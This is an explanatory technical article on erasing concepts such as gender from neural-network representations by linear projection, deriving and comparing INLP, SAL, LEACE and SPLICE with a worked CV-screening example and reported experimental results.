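# Erasing a concept from a neural network by projection: spectral removal, SPLICE, and edits written into the weights

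## What does it mean to erase a concept from a network?

Concept erasure is a family of methods for deleting information about one property, such as a person's gender, from the numbers that a neural network computes internally, while changing those numbers as little as possible in other respects. Researchers use it to keep a trained model from basing its predictions on that property, and to find out whether the model was doing so. Projection methods delete the information with a single linear operation, without retraining the network.

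A standard example is a model that screens CVs. The employer wants gender to play no part, but many professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing gender carelessly may also make the model worse at predicting a candidate's profession (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*).

Deleting names and pronouns from text only partly reduces a classifier's gender bias. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from 397,340 online biographies, then trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. For each occupation, they compared how often the classifiers correctly identified the women and the men in it. The gaps shrank but persisted, and they still followed the existing gender balance of the occupations. For a recurrent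 neural network, the correlation between gap and balance fell only from 0.82 to 0.74. Other words in a biography also indicate gender, and large language models can use even subtler cues. When Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a college affiliation to anonymised CVs, several models began to favour candidates from historically Black colleges. Because such cues remain after names and pronouns are deleted, there is a case for intervening later, once the network has turned the words into numbers.

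### Representations and probes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights W, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The list of numbers a layer computes for an input is the input's representation at that layer, written x (many papers say "activation" or "embedding"). A representation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space; for the language model BERT, d is 768. Each input has a task label y, which the model should predict (here, the profession), and a concept label z, which gives the concept to erase (here, the gender).

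A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and decides based on the total, w·x + b, called its score. The last layer of a classification network is typically a linear classifier, so it could use anything a linear classifier can find in the last representation.

Researchers also train linear classifiers, called probes, only to measure what a network's representations contain. They freeze the network, collect representations, and fit a probe to predict some property from them. If a probe predicts gender well from a CV's representation, then the representation contains gender in a form that a linear classifier can use. Probing has become one of the main ways to analyse language models, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limitations.

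### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept might occupy a direction in this space goes back to work on word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". A low-dimensional subspace captured much of the gender bias, and the researchers used it to remove the bias from words like "nurse" while leaving gender in words like "father".

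The linear subspace hypothesis generalises this finding. As stated in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), it holds that a linear subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin) contains all of the information about a concept. Under this hypothesis, gender in the CV screener would be a line, and deleting the line would delete gender whichever way the model's bias ran. This has some practical value, since Karvonen and Marks found biases in favour of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes such patterns as widespread but notes that the direction may depend on how the job description and the task are framed.

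Researchers have not settled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak form has plenty of support, including evidence for gender in the last layer of LLaMA 2 7B, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Results also depend on how researchers define the feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for "black stone or white stone" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. A successful probe is also weaker evidence than it may look. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points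 out that a linear boundary can separate two classes even when there is no one consistent direction that a researcher could manipulate.

So whether gender lies along a line at a given layer of a given model needs to be tested. The erasure methods' mathematical guarantee holds either way, because it concerns only what linear classifiers can do. If true, the hypothesis would give us a reason to think that stopping linear classifiers from detecting the concept also stops most other uses of it.

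### Projections

A projection is a linear map, given by a square matrix P, that satisfies P² = P, so applying it a second time changes nothing more. It works like sunlight casting shadows on flat ground. Each point in the air is moved along a ray to the ground, and a point already on the ground stays where it is. The ground is the range of the projection, the subspace that contains all its outputs. The direction of the rays is its kernel, the set of directions that the projection sends to zero. Two points that differ only along a ray have the same shadow, so they can't be distinguished after the projection.

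When the sun is directly overhead, its rays meet the ground at a right angle and the projection is orthogonal. When the sun is lower, the projection is oblique. The direction of the rays and the ground are the two subspaces, and either can change while the other stays fixed.

### Linear guardedness

The usual definition of successful erasure is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the representation x better than a constant guess. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) made this exact by requiring that, for every loss function convex in the score (such as logistic or squared loss), no score of the form w·x + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant score. They proved that this requirement is equivalent to each of two conditions that are much easier to check. For a binary concept, the first is that both groups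 have the same mean representation, and the second is that Cov(x,z), the vector of covariances between each coordinate of x and the concept label z, is zero.

The link between the second and third conditions is arithmetic. Code z as +1 and −1, let p be the share of +1, and write μ₊ and μ₋ for the two group means. Then

Cov(x,z) = 2p(1−p)(μ₊ − μ₋),

and since p is neither 0 nor 1, the covariance vanishes exactly when the means coincide.

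If the group means are equal, guardedness follows from the convexity of the loss. For any linear classifier, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at the group's average score (Jensen's inequality). That average score is w·μ + b, where μ is the group mean. If the means are equal, both groups have the same average score, and a classifier that always outputs this score does at least as well as the original.

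Conversely, if no linear classifier beats the best constant guess, Cov(x,z) must be zero. Under logistic loss, the best constant guess assigns probability p to everyone and has w = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w at that point is proportional to −Cov(x,z). If the covariance is not zero, a small step of w in its direction gives a linear classifier with lower loss.

Now apply a projection, so that the classifier receives Px. Covariance passes through linear maps, which gives

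Cov(Px, z) = P Cov(x,z).

The projected representation is therefore linearly guarded exactly when P sends Cov(x,z) to zero, meaning that the kernel of P contains Cov(x,z). Adding a constant vector afterwards does not change the covariance. For a concept with k categories, Cov(x,z) has one column per category, and the kernel must contain them all. The columns sum to zero, so the projection needs to remove at most k − 1 dimensions. Erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT removed only 17 of its 768 dimensions.

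This condition constrains the projection's kernel but not its range. The range can be any subspace complementary to the kernel, and the guarantee is the same for each. The main methods of this kind are spectral attribute removal (SAL), LEACE and SPLICE. All three can share the same kernel, as Holstege and colleagues observe, but they differ in how they choose the range.

The guarantee also covers only expected loss, so it is narrower than "no linear classifier can detect gender" might suggest. Two groups with equal means can still have differently shaped distributions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that some linear scores may then rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance. The covariance is also estimated from a sample, and the means are exactly equal only on that sample.

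### Hiding, preventing and testing

People erase concepts for different reasons, and the same projection can be adequate for one and useless for another.

Sometimes the purpose of erasure is to hide an attribute from whoever receives the representations. He et al. consider a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train a detector for a collapsed lung. The hospital does not want to reveal which patients had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. A participating site might know which of its own patients had a tube, train a model on its own patients' data, and apply it to everyone else's. That model could be nonlinear, and linear guardedness gives no assurance against nonlinear models. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, found that when one fits a projection on a whole dataset and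 then publishes the projected data, items tend to end up close to items with the opposite label. A grouping algorithm that exploits this could sometimes reconstruct the original labels. Johansson concludes that projection does not protect privacy, though he regards it as useful for its original purpose of keeping a trained model from relying on a concept.

That purpose is easier to meet because we know what will use the representation, namely the rest of the network. If only a linear output layer follows, guardedness ensures that every linear score has the same mean for men and for women. If many nonlinear layers follow, one has to measure the effect on the model's decisions, as Karvonen and Marks did for CV screening. Their unedited models showed differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points between groups, and an edit along the race and gender directions brought these below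 2.5 points. Neutralising the influence of race and gender on this decision was a more modest goal than removing the models' whole understanding of gender. They say that an edited model might still associate nursing with women.

Erasure can also serve as an experiment. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed removing a property from a representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does not, the model probably was not using the property. They found no correlation between how well a probe can predict a property and how much the task depends on it. Belrose and colleagues later repeated the experiment on BERT with a form of erasure that alters the representation less. Removing part of speech from a single layer hurt word prediction most at layer 11, although probes read part of speech best from earlier layers. Deleting too much is the worst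 fault in such an experiment, because a drop in performance may then come from the loss of other information.

### At run time or in the weights

The change can be made to the network's representations or to its weights. A run-time projection changes the representations during each forward pass and leaves the weights alone, so removing the projection restores the original model. Karvonen and Marks made a similar edit. At every layer, and for every word or piece of a word in the text, it measures how far the representation extends along the gender direction and resets that value to the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

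The alternative is to change the weight matrix W, so that the layer responds differently to the same x. The two approaches can be equivalent when a projection P comes directly before the layer. The layer then computes W(Px), which equals (WP)x, so one can store WP in place of W and drop the separate projection. This is called folding. But a change to the weights can also leave gender in the representation and change only how the next layer uses it.

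### A running example

A case with two coordinates is small enough to work by hand and already separates the main methods. Suppose that a CV screener's representation is x = (x₁, x₂), centred so that each coordinate averages zero. The concept label z is +1 for women and −1 for men; the task label y is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Each label is balanced, with half of the CVs on either side. The remaining data are:

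| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Σ, the covariance matrix of x | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | each coordinate has variance 2, and their covariance is 1 |
| Cov(x,z) | (1, 0) | women average (1, 0), men (−1, 0) |
| Cov(x,y) | (1, 1) | nurses average (1, 1), surgeons (−1, −1) |

The first coordinate varies with both gender and profession, and the second varies only with profession. The two coordinates are also correlated, which affects the choice of projection.

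Linear guardedness requires that P send (1, 0) to zero. Apart from the zero matrix, which would delete everything, every projection that does so has the form

P = [[0, a], [0, 1]], so that Px = (a·x₂, x₂).

For any value of a, x₁ disappears from the output and Cov(Px, z) is zero. The choice of a determines the range of P, which is the line through (a, 1) on which all the projected CVs lie. It therefore also determines how far each CV moves and how much of the difference between nurses and surgeons survives.

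## How do spectral methods and LEACE choose the directions to remove?

To erase gender from the CV screener, a projection has to make the covariance Cov(x,z) zero. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) and LEACE both use this covariance to calculate which directions to remove. Earlier methods searched for the directions by training classifiers, which was slow and often removed far more than necessary.

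### Removing what a probe finds

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe to predict the concept, then removes the component of each representation that lies along the probe's weight vector, so that the probe gives every input the same score. A new probe can usually still predict the concept from what remains, so INLP repeats these steps until new probes do no better than guessing the majority class. On BERT representations of biographies, INLP used 300 probes, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

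The running example shows why one round is not enough. A probe fitted by least squares has the weights Σ⁻¹Cov(x,z), here (2/3, −1/3). Its second weight is negative because x₂ varies with x₁ but not with gender, so subtracting some of x₂ cancels noise in x₁. This direction is good for predicting gender but is the wrong one to delete, because after an orthogonal projection removes it, the covariance with gender is (1/5, 2/5) rather than zero. All the CVs now lie on the line through the origin and (1, 2). The second round deletes that line too and leaves nothing, although deleting (1, 0) alone would have been enough.

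Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues treated erasure as a game in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022). One player chooses a linear predictor to minimise the loss at predicting the concept, and the other chooses an orthogonal projection of fixed rank to maximise that loss. With squared loss, an exact solution is to remove Cov(x,z). They found no formula for logistic loss, so their method, RLACE, uses gradient steps to search a larger, convex set of matrices. On BERT biographies, removing one direction with RLACE cut the accuracy of gender probes from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority. Profession accuracy barely changed (79.1% to 78.9%). INLP had to remove about 100 directions to hide gender equally well, and by then profession accuracy was 71.9%.

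*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes a much simpler way to find the direction when one is enough. Its method, mean projection, subtracts one group's mean representation from the other's and removes the resulting direction. For a binary concept, this difference is parallel to Cov(x,z), so a single projection achieves linear guardedness.

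On GloVe word embeddings divided into male-associated, female-associated and neutral groups, mean projection and INLP both reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to about one in three, which is chance for three groups. The similarity between word vectors agreed better with human judgements of similarity after INLP (a correlation of 0.489) than after mean projection (0.373), but adding projections along random directions to mean projection produced the same improvement. INLP's apparent gain therefore probably came from removing many dimensions, regardless of what they contained.

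### Spectral attribute removal

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, developed SAL, which also covers concepts with more than two categories. It has four steps:

1. Centre x and z, and estimate Cov(x,z) by averaging the products xzᵀ over the labelled examples. The result is a matrix with d rows and one column for each coordinate of z.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition, Cov(x,z) = USVᵀ. The columns of U are unit vectors in representation space, at right angles to one another; the columns of V are the same for the space of labels. S is zero except on its diagonal, which lists the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.
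3. Choose a number k, and put the first k columns of U into a matrix Uₖ.
4. Project onto the remaining directions with P = I − UₖUₖᵀ.

The decomposition ranks directions by how strongly they covary with the concept. The first columns, u₁ and v₁, are the unit vectors that give the largest covariance between u₁ᵀx and v₁ᵀz, and σ₁ is that covariance. Each later pair gives the largest covariance among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. A direction with a singular value of zero does not covary with the concept.

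SAL removes the leading directions of Cov(x,z), because they contain the most information about the concept, and keeps the weak ones. People normally use such a decomposition to compress data, so they keep the leading directions and discard the rest as close to noise. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and canonical correlation analysis keeps those most correlated with a second set of variables. The "gold" in the paper's title refers to the weak directions that SAL keeps.

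Shao and colleagues set a threshold α and choose the smallest k for which σ₁/σₖ₊₁ is greater than α. They therefore stop once the next direction is more than α times weaker than the strongest, which can leave some covariance behind. For full linear guardedness, k must equal the rank of Cov(x,z), the number of its nonzero singular values, because the removed directions must span all of its columns.

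A binary concept coded as +1 and −1 has only one column. Call it s. The leading singular vector is then s divided by its length, and SAL becomes

P = I − ssᵀ/(sᵀs),

which is the same as mean projection. In the running example s = (1, 0), so P = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. SAL sets the first coordinate of every CV to zero and leaves the second alone.

### SAL's results

The first test used GloVe embeddings of the 150,000 most common words. Shao and colleagues took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Removing one direction did not change the classifier's accuracy, but removing two lowered it to 50.2%.

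This is odd, since one direction should be enough for two groups. A likely explanation is that the data were not fully centred. If z has one column per group and neither x nor z is centred, the columns of the estimated matrix are proportional to the two group means. When these means are similar, the leading direction is roughly their average, which has little to do with gender, and only the second direction captures the difference between them. With proper centring, the matrix has rank one, so removing one direction is enough.

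Two further tests measured the effect on a task. In the first, a classifier predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the concept was whether its author wrote African American or Standard American English, as estimated from the demographics of the author's neighbourhood. The researchers varied the share of positive tweets written by African American English writers from 50% to 80%, and the share of negative tweets from 50% to 20%, which made dialect an increasingly useful cue. In the second, a classifier predicted professions from the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with gender as the concept. As in that study, the fairness measure was the gap in true positive rates, which is the difference between groups in how often the classifier recognises a true member of a class. The profession test combined these gaps into a root mean square.

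| Task | Accuracy: original | INLP | SAL, k = 2 | Gap: original | INLP | SAL, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sentiment, 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Sentiment, 70% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Sentiment, 80% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Professions, FastText | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
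| Professions, BERT | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

SAL hardly affected accuracy. INLP produced smaller gaps in three of the six rows but lost accuracy in all three. Its gap of 0.01 in the 80% condition is unimpressive, because a classifier with 52% accuracy on balanced data is close to guessing, and guessing treats both groups alike. On professions, INLP does trade accuracy for a smaller gap, and someone who cared more about the gap could reasonably prefer it.

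Labels for attributes like race can be hard or even illegal to collect, so Shao and colleagues repeated the sentiment test with dialect labels for only 5,000 tweets. They call this 5% of the training data, which implies 100,000 tweets, but elsewhere they give the training set as 10,000. They seem to have averaged the results over ten random subsets. With k = 2, SAL kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original and reduced the gap to between 0.09 and 0.17. INLP's accuracy fell to between 57% and 59%. SAL was unreliable with k = 1. In the 50% condition, the gap rose from 0.14 to 0.41.

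SAL is also fast because it needs only one average and one decomposition of a narrow matrix. On the BERT biographies, it found the projection in 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for INLP.

### The kernel version

SAL removes only linear relationships between x and z. If men's and women's representations had the same mean but the men's were more spread out along some direction, the squared coordinate along that direction would still help predict gender.

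A natural remedy is to add squares and products of coordinates to the representation, and then apply SAL to the longer vector φ(x). For a long representation this vector is enormous, and for some choices of φ it is infinite. Kernel methods avoid computing it by using a function K(x,x′) that gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) directly. The kernel (1 + xᵀx′)², for instance, corresponds to a φ made up of a constant, the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products. (This sense of "kernel" has nothing to do with the kernel of a projection.)

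For n examples, the kernel version, kSAL, builds one n × n matrix of these inner products for the representations and another for the labels. The leading eigenvectors of the product of the two matrices give the directions in the space of φ that covary most with the concept. kSAL removes these directions and outputs new coordinates for each example.

On the word embeddings, removing two directions reduced the accuracy of the matching nonlinear classifiers to about chance. Results on tasks were mixed. With 15,000 biographies and the squared kernel, the gap fell from 0.33 to 0.25 and profession accuracy stayed at 77%. With the radial basis function kernel, which compares examples by distance, the gap rose from 0.23 to 0.31.

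Anyone who wants to correct an existing network faces two further obstacles. First, a classifier trained on x cannot take kSAL's output as input, because that output is no longer a vector in the original space. Second, the protection depends on the choice of kernel. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extended the RLACE game to kernels in a similar way, but according to *LEACE*, work on both approaches found that erasing a concept for one kernel does not reliably erase it for others.

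### Deriving LEACE

SAL uses an orthogonal projection, which Shao and colleagues justified by the small change it makes. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But linear guardedness doesn't determine which subspace to project onto, and a projection onto a different one may make smaller changes.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the matrix P that minimises the mean squared change E‖Px − x‖², subject to P Cov(x,z) = 0. The solution for a binary concept follows from ordinary regression. Assume for now that x is centred and that its covariance matrix Σ is invertible.

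Each coordinate of Px is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, and guardedness requires each of these sums to be uncorrelated with z. The total squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the coordinates, so we can solve for each coordinate separately. For xᵢ, this means finding the weighted sum closest to xᵢ among those uncorrelated with z.

Now define t = sᵀΣ⁻¹x. Up to a constant factor, this is the best linear prediction of gender from the representation. For any weighted sum aᵀx,

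Cov(aᵀx, t) = aᵀΣΣ⁻¹s = aᵀs = Cov(aᵀx, z).

A weighted sum is therefore uncorrelated with gender exactly when it is uncorrelated with t. Since t is itself a weighted sum of the coordinates, the closest permissible substitute for xᵢ is what remains after regressing xᵢ on t. The regression coefficients for all coordinates together are Cov(x,t)/Var(t) = s/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s). Subtracting the predicted part gives Px = x − st/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s), and hence

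P = I − ssᵀΣ⁻¹/(sᵀΣ⁻¹s).

LEACE predicts gender from the CV, works out how much of each coordinate that prediction accounts for, and subtracts that amount. SAL instead applies the projection I − ssᵀ/(sᵀs). Both methods move every CV along the same direction, s, and differ only in how far they move it. SAL uses sᵀx to set the distance, and LEACE uses sᵀΣ⁻¹x, which takes account of the correlations among coordinates.

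The paper presents the same projection as three steps:

1. Whiten the data by multiplying x by Σ^(-1/2), so that every direction has unit variance and no two directions at right angles are correlated. The covariance with the concept becomes s̃ = Σ^(-1/2)s.
2. Remove s̃ by the orthogonal projection I − s̃s̃ᵀ/(s̃ᵀs̃).
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by Σ^(1/2).

Multiplying the three matrices together gives the formula above. The second step can be an orthogonal projection because whitened data have no correlations between orthogonal directions, but the complete map is usually oblique.

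The same projection minimises the mean squared change however the coordinates' errors are weighted, because each coordinate has its own separate solution. This makes squared distance a reasonable measure of damage even though some coordinates could affect the network much more than others. Belrose and colleagues proved that the result holds for every norm that comes from an inner product.

For a concept with several categories, s becomes a matrix, and the second step removes every direction spanned by its whitened columns. If some directions have no variance in the data, Σ has no inverse, so the method uses a pseudoinverse. The same projection works for a continuous concept such as age if guardedness is defined in terms of squared loss.

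### The offset

Real representations rarely have a mean of zero. If their mean is μ, then P alone would move it to Pμ. This shift does nothing for erasure, but it does count as change. The mean squared change of the map Px + b splits into two parts:

E‖P(x − μ) − (x − μ)‖² + ‖Pμ + b − μ‖².

The first term does not depend on b, and the second is zero when b = μ − Pμ. The full LEACE map is therefore μ + P(x − μ), which projects each representation's deviation from the mean and then adds the mean back.

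We estimate μ, Σ and s from labelled CVs, and can then apply the map to new CVs without knowing their gender. If each input's label is available, a smaller edit is possible, which Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE. For a binary concept, it shifts each group so that its mean equals the overall mean.

### The running example

For the CV screener, s = (1, 0) and Σ⁻¹ = ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. This gives sᵀΣ⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3) and sᵀΣ⁻¹s = 2/3, so

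P = I − [[1, −½], [0, 0]] = [[0, ½], [0, 1]].

SAL replaces x₁ with zero, and LEACE replaces it with x₂/2. Because the two coordinates are correlated, x₂ can be used to estimate x₁, and x₂/2 is the best linear guess. This guess contains no linear information about gender, because x₂ does not covary with gender.

Every permissible projection of rank one replaces x₁ by ax₂ for some a. The mean squared change is

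E(x₁ − ax₂)² = 2 − 2a + 2a²,

which is 2 for SAL (a = 0) and reaches its minimum of 1.5 for LEACE (a = ½). Had the coordinates been uncorrelated, the two methods would have agreed. Oracle LEACE would subtract (1, 0) from each woman's representation and add it to each man's, for a change of only 1, but the screener would need to know every applicant's gender.

### LEACE's results

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the last layer of BERT on the biographies dataset. LEACE reduced gender probes to chance accuracy by removing one dimension. RLACE came close to the same result but took about a hundred times as long. After erasure with LEACE, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the projected representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap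 to 0.158. Guardedness applies to women and men overall, so differences can remain between women and men within one profession.

Their second experiment compared LEACE with SAL in language models, where the erased representation passes through many more layers. They removed part of speech from the input to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Erasing a concept at one layer changes what later layers receive, so they fitted the projections in order, each on representations altered by the earlier projections. They measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

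| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models tested, including these four. Since both methods remove the same number of dimensions, the researchers attribute the difference to SAL's greater harm to other information, and conclude that SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the models depend on part of speech. The evidence for this is good, but their version of SAL also lacked an offset, which may explain some of the difference. LEACE still did substantial damage, leaving both Pythia models in the table worse than a baseline that uses only token frequency.

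Oblique projections can also lengthen a vector, which orthogonal projections never do. In the running example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to the longer vector (½, 1). This lengthening, repeated over many layers, sometimes made representations grow until the model's output was no longer a number. Belrose and colleagues solved the problem by mixing the LEACE and SAL matrices whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. Both matrices send Cov(x,z) to zero, so any mixture does too. In the running example, the mixtures are the projections with a between 0 and ½.

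*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies an orthogonalised version of LEACE to remove the linear information, then trains a projection to make the groups' whole distributions match. It includes the LEACE step because this training does not guarantee equal means.

Neither SAL nor LEACE uses the task label y. In the running example, the covariance with profession is (1, 1) before erasure, (0, 1) after SAL and (½, 1) after LEACE. LEACE keeps more of this covariance than SAL only because x₂ happens to predict x₁. SPLICE requires all of it to be kept.

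## How does SPLICE protect the information a task needs?

SPLICE is a projection that achieves linear guardedness without changing the covariance between the representation and the task label. To do this, it usually has to change the representation more than LEACE does, and the extra change becomes very large when the concept and the task are hard to separate.

The June 2025 preprint by Holstege and colleagues calls the method SPLICE, and the version published at NeurIPS 2025 calls it SPLINCE, for "Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation". SpLiCE is a different method, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). It works on CLIP, a network that maps images and captions into one shared space, and approximates an image's representation by combining a few caption representations, one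 per concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes SpLiCE as mainly a tool for interpretation, but it can also be used for erasure, which makes the two methods easy to confuse. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) cite it as an erasure method alongside LEACE and SPLINCE in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*.

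### Why erasing gender damages profession

Suppose that a network stores gender along a direction g and profession along a direction h, so that

x = zg + yh + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to both labels. Let g and h be unit vectors at right angles, let both labels be balanced, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

Cov(x,z) = g + rh and Cov(x,y) = h + rg.

If three-quarters of the women are nurses and three-quarters of the men are surgeons, r is 0.5. The covariances with gender and profession are then only 37° apart, even though the network stores gender and profession at right angles. Deleting g alone would not achieve guardedness, because a linear classifier could still guess gender from profession. The projection has to delete g + rh, which is partly profession. An orthogonal projection, like SAL's, therefore shortens the covariance with profession by 40%.

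The covariances can also overlap when the labels are independent, because a network may store two features along directions that are not at right angles. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied an extreme case in a small network that compresses 16 independent features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They placed two of the features in exactly opposite directions. Fitting LEACE to one of them reduced the network's ability to detect it to chance, but also raised the average squared error for the other from 0.020 to 0.044.

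### Keeping the task by weakening the guarantee

Before SPLICE, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argued in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* that removal methods were "overzealous" and deleted features the task needed. They instead jointly estimated two orthogonal subspaces, one for the concept and one for the task, and removed only the concept's. But Holstege and colleagues point out in the SPLICE paper that such methods give up linear guardedness.

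The running example shows why. The covariance with gender, Cov(x,z), is (1, 0), and the covariance with profession, Cov(x,y), is (1, 1). To protect profession, one could delete only the part of (1, 0) that is at right angles to (1, 1), which is (½, −½). The resulting orthogonal projection replaces both coordinates with their average. It keeps the covariance with profession at (1, 1), and its mean squared change is 1, less than for SAL or LEACE. But the covariance with gender is now (½, ½), so a linear classifier can still predict gender.

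An orthogonal projection has its kernel and range at right angles, so it can delete all of Cov(x,z) and keep all of Cov(x,y) only if those two are already at right angles. An oblique projection doesn't have this restriction, because its kernel and range can meet at other angles.

### The optimisation problem

SPLICE takes LEACE's problem and adds one constraint. It looks for the matrix P that minimises

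E‖Px − x‖²

subject to

P Cov(x,z) = 0 and P Cov(x,y) = Cov(x,y).

The first constraint is linear guardedness. For a binary task, the second constraint preserves the length and direction of the difference between the average representations of, for example, nurses and surgeons. The gap between the average scores that any existing linear classifier gives the two groups therefore stays the same. The classifier's accuracy can still change, because it also depends on how widely scores vary around those averages.

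Fitting the projection requires Σ and the two covariances. It doesn't require the covariance between gender and profession, so in principle the gender and profession labels could come from different samples of CVs, as long as both samples represent the same population. Once fitted, the projection can be applied to a new CV without either label. As with LEACE, one applies P to the deviation from the mean and then adds the mean back.

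He and colleagues proved that when the task and concept labels are associated, guardedness can hold both overall and within each task class only if the erasure destroys all linear information about the task. SPLICE's second constraint forbids destroying that information.

### The closed form

The solution is

P = Σ^(1/2) V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ Σ^(-1/2).

Whitening turns the columns of Cov(x,z) into a set of vectors that span the whitened concept subspace, and the columns of Cov(x,y) into vectors that span the whitened task subspace. The matrices U and V are built from these two subspaces:

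- The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for everything at right angles to the concept subspace.
- The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the task subspace together with everything at right angles to both the concept and the task.

The formula's operations apply from right to left. Σ^(-1/2) whitens the representation. Uᵀ then measures it along every direction at right angles to the concept, which removes the information along the concept direction. Many whitened vectors share the same measurements, but only one of them lies in the subspace spanned by V. Multiplying the measurements by (UᵀV)⁻¹ gives that vector's coordinates, V converts the coordinates into the vector, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening.

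In the shadow analogy, the rays run along the concept subspace, and V spans the ground. In whitened space, LEACE's ground is always perpendicular to the rays. SPLICE tilts the ground until it contains the task subspace. The projection doesn't move points on the ground, so it preserves the covariance with the task. If V equals U, UᵀV is the identity matrix and the middle of the formula becomes UUᵀ, which is LEACE's orthogonal projection.

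To see why this gives the smallest change, let D be the change that the projection makes in whitened space, so that D = V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ − I for SPLICE. The constraints require D to cancel concept vectors and to be zero on task vectors, which fixes its effect on every combination of the two. They do not restrict its effect on directions orthogonal to both subspaces. Whitened data vary equally in all directions, so the mean squared change is a sum of separate contributions, one for each direction in an orthonormal basis. The constraints fix the total contribution from the span of the two subspaces. The other contributions are smallest when they are zero, which happens only if the projection leaves the orthogonal directions unchanged, as SPLICE does. SPLICE is therefore the unique solution when Σ is invertible.

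### A gender score that ignores profession

SPLICE has a simpler form when the concept and the task are both binary. Let q = Cov(x,y) and, as before, s = Cov(x,z). LEACE moves each representation along s in proportion to the gender score t = sᵀΣ⁻¹x, which removes covariance with profession whenever t covaries with profession.

SPLICE first corrects the score. It subtracts just enough of the corresponding profession score, qᵀΣ⁻¹x, to make the covariance with profession zero:

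t* = t − c·qᵀΣ⁻¹x, where c = (sᵀΣ⁻¹q)/(qᵀΣ⁻¹q).

It then applies

Px = x − s t*/Cov(t*, z).

The edit satisfies both constraints. The subtracted term's covariance with gender is exactly s, so subtracting it reduces Cov(x,z) to zero. Its covariance with profession is zero, so q is unchanged.

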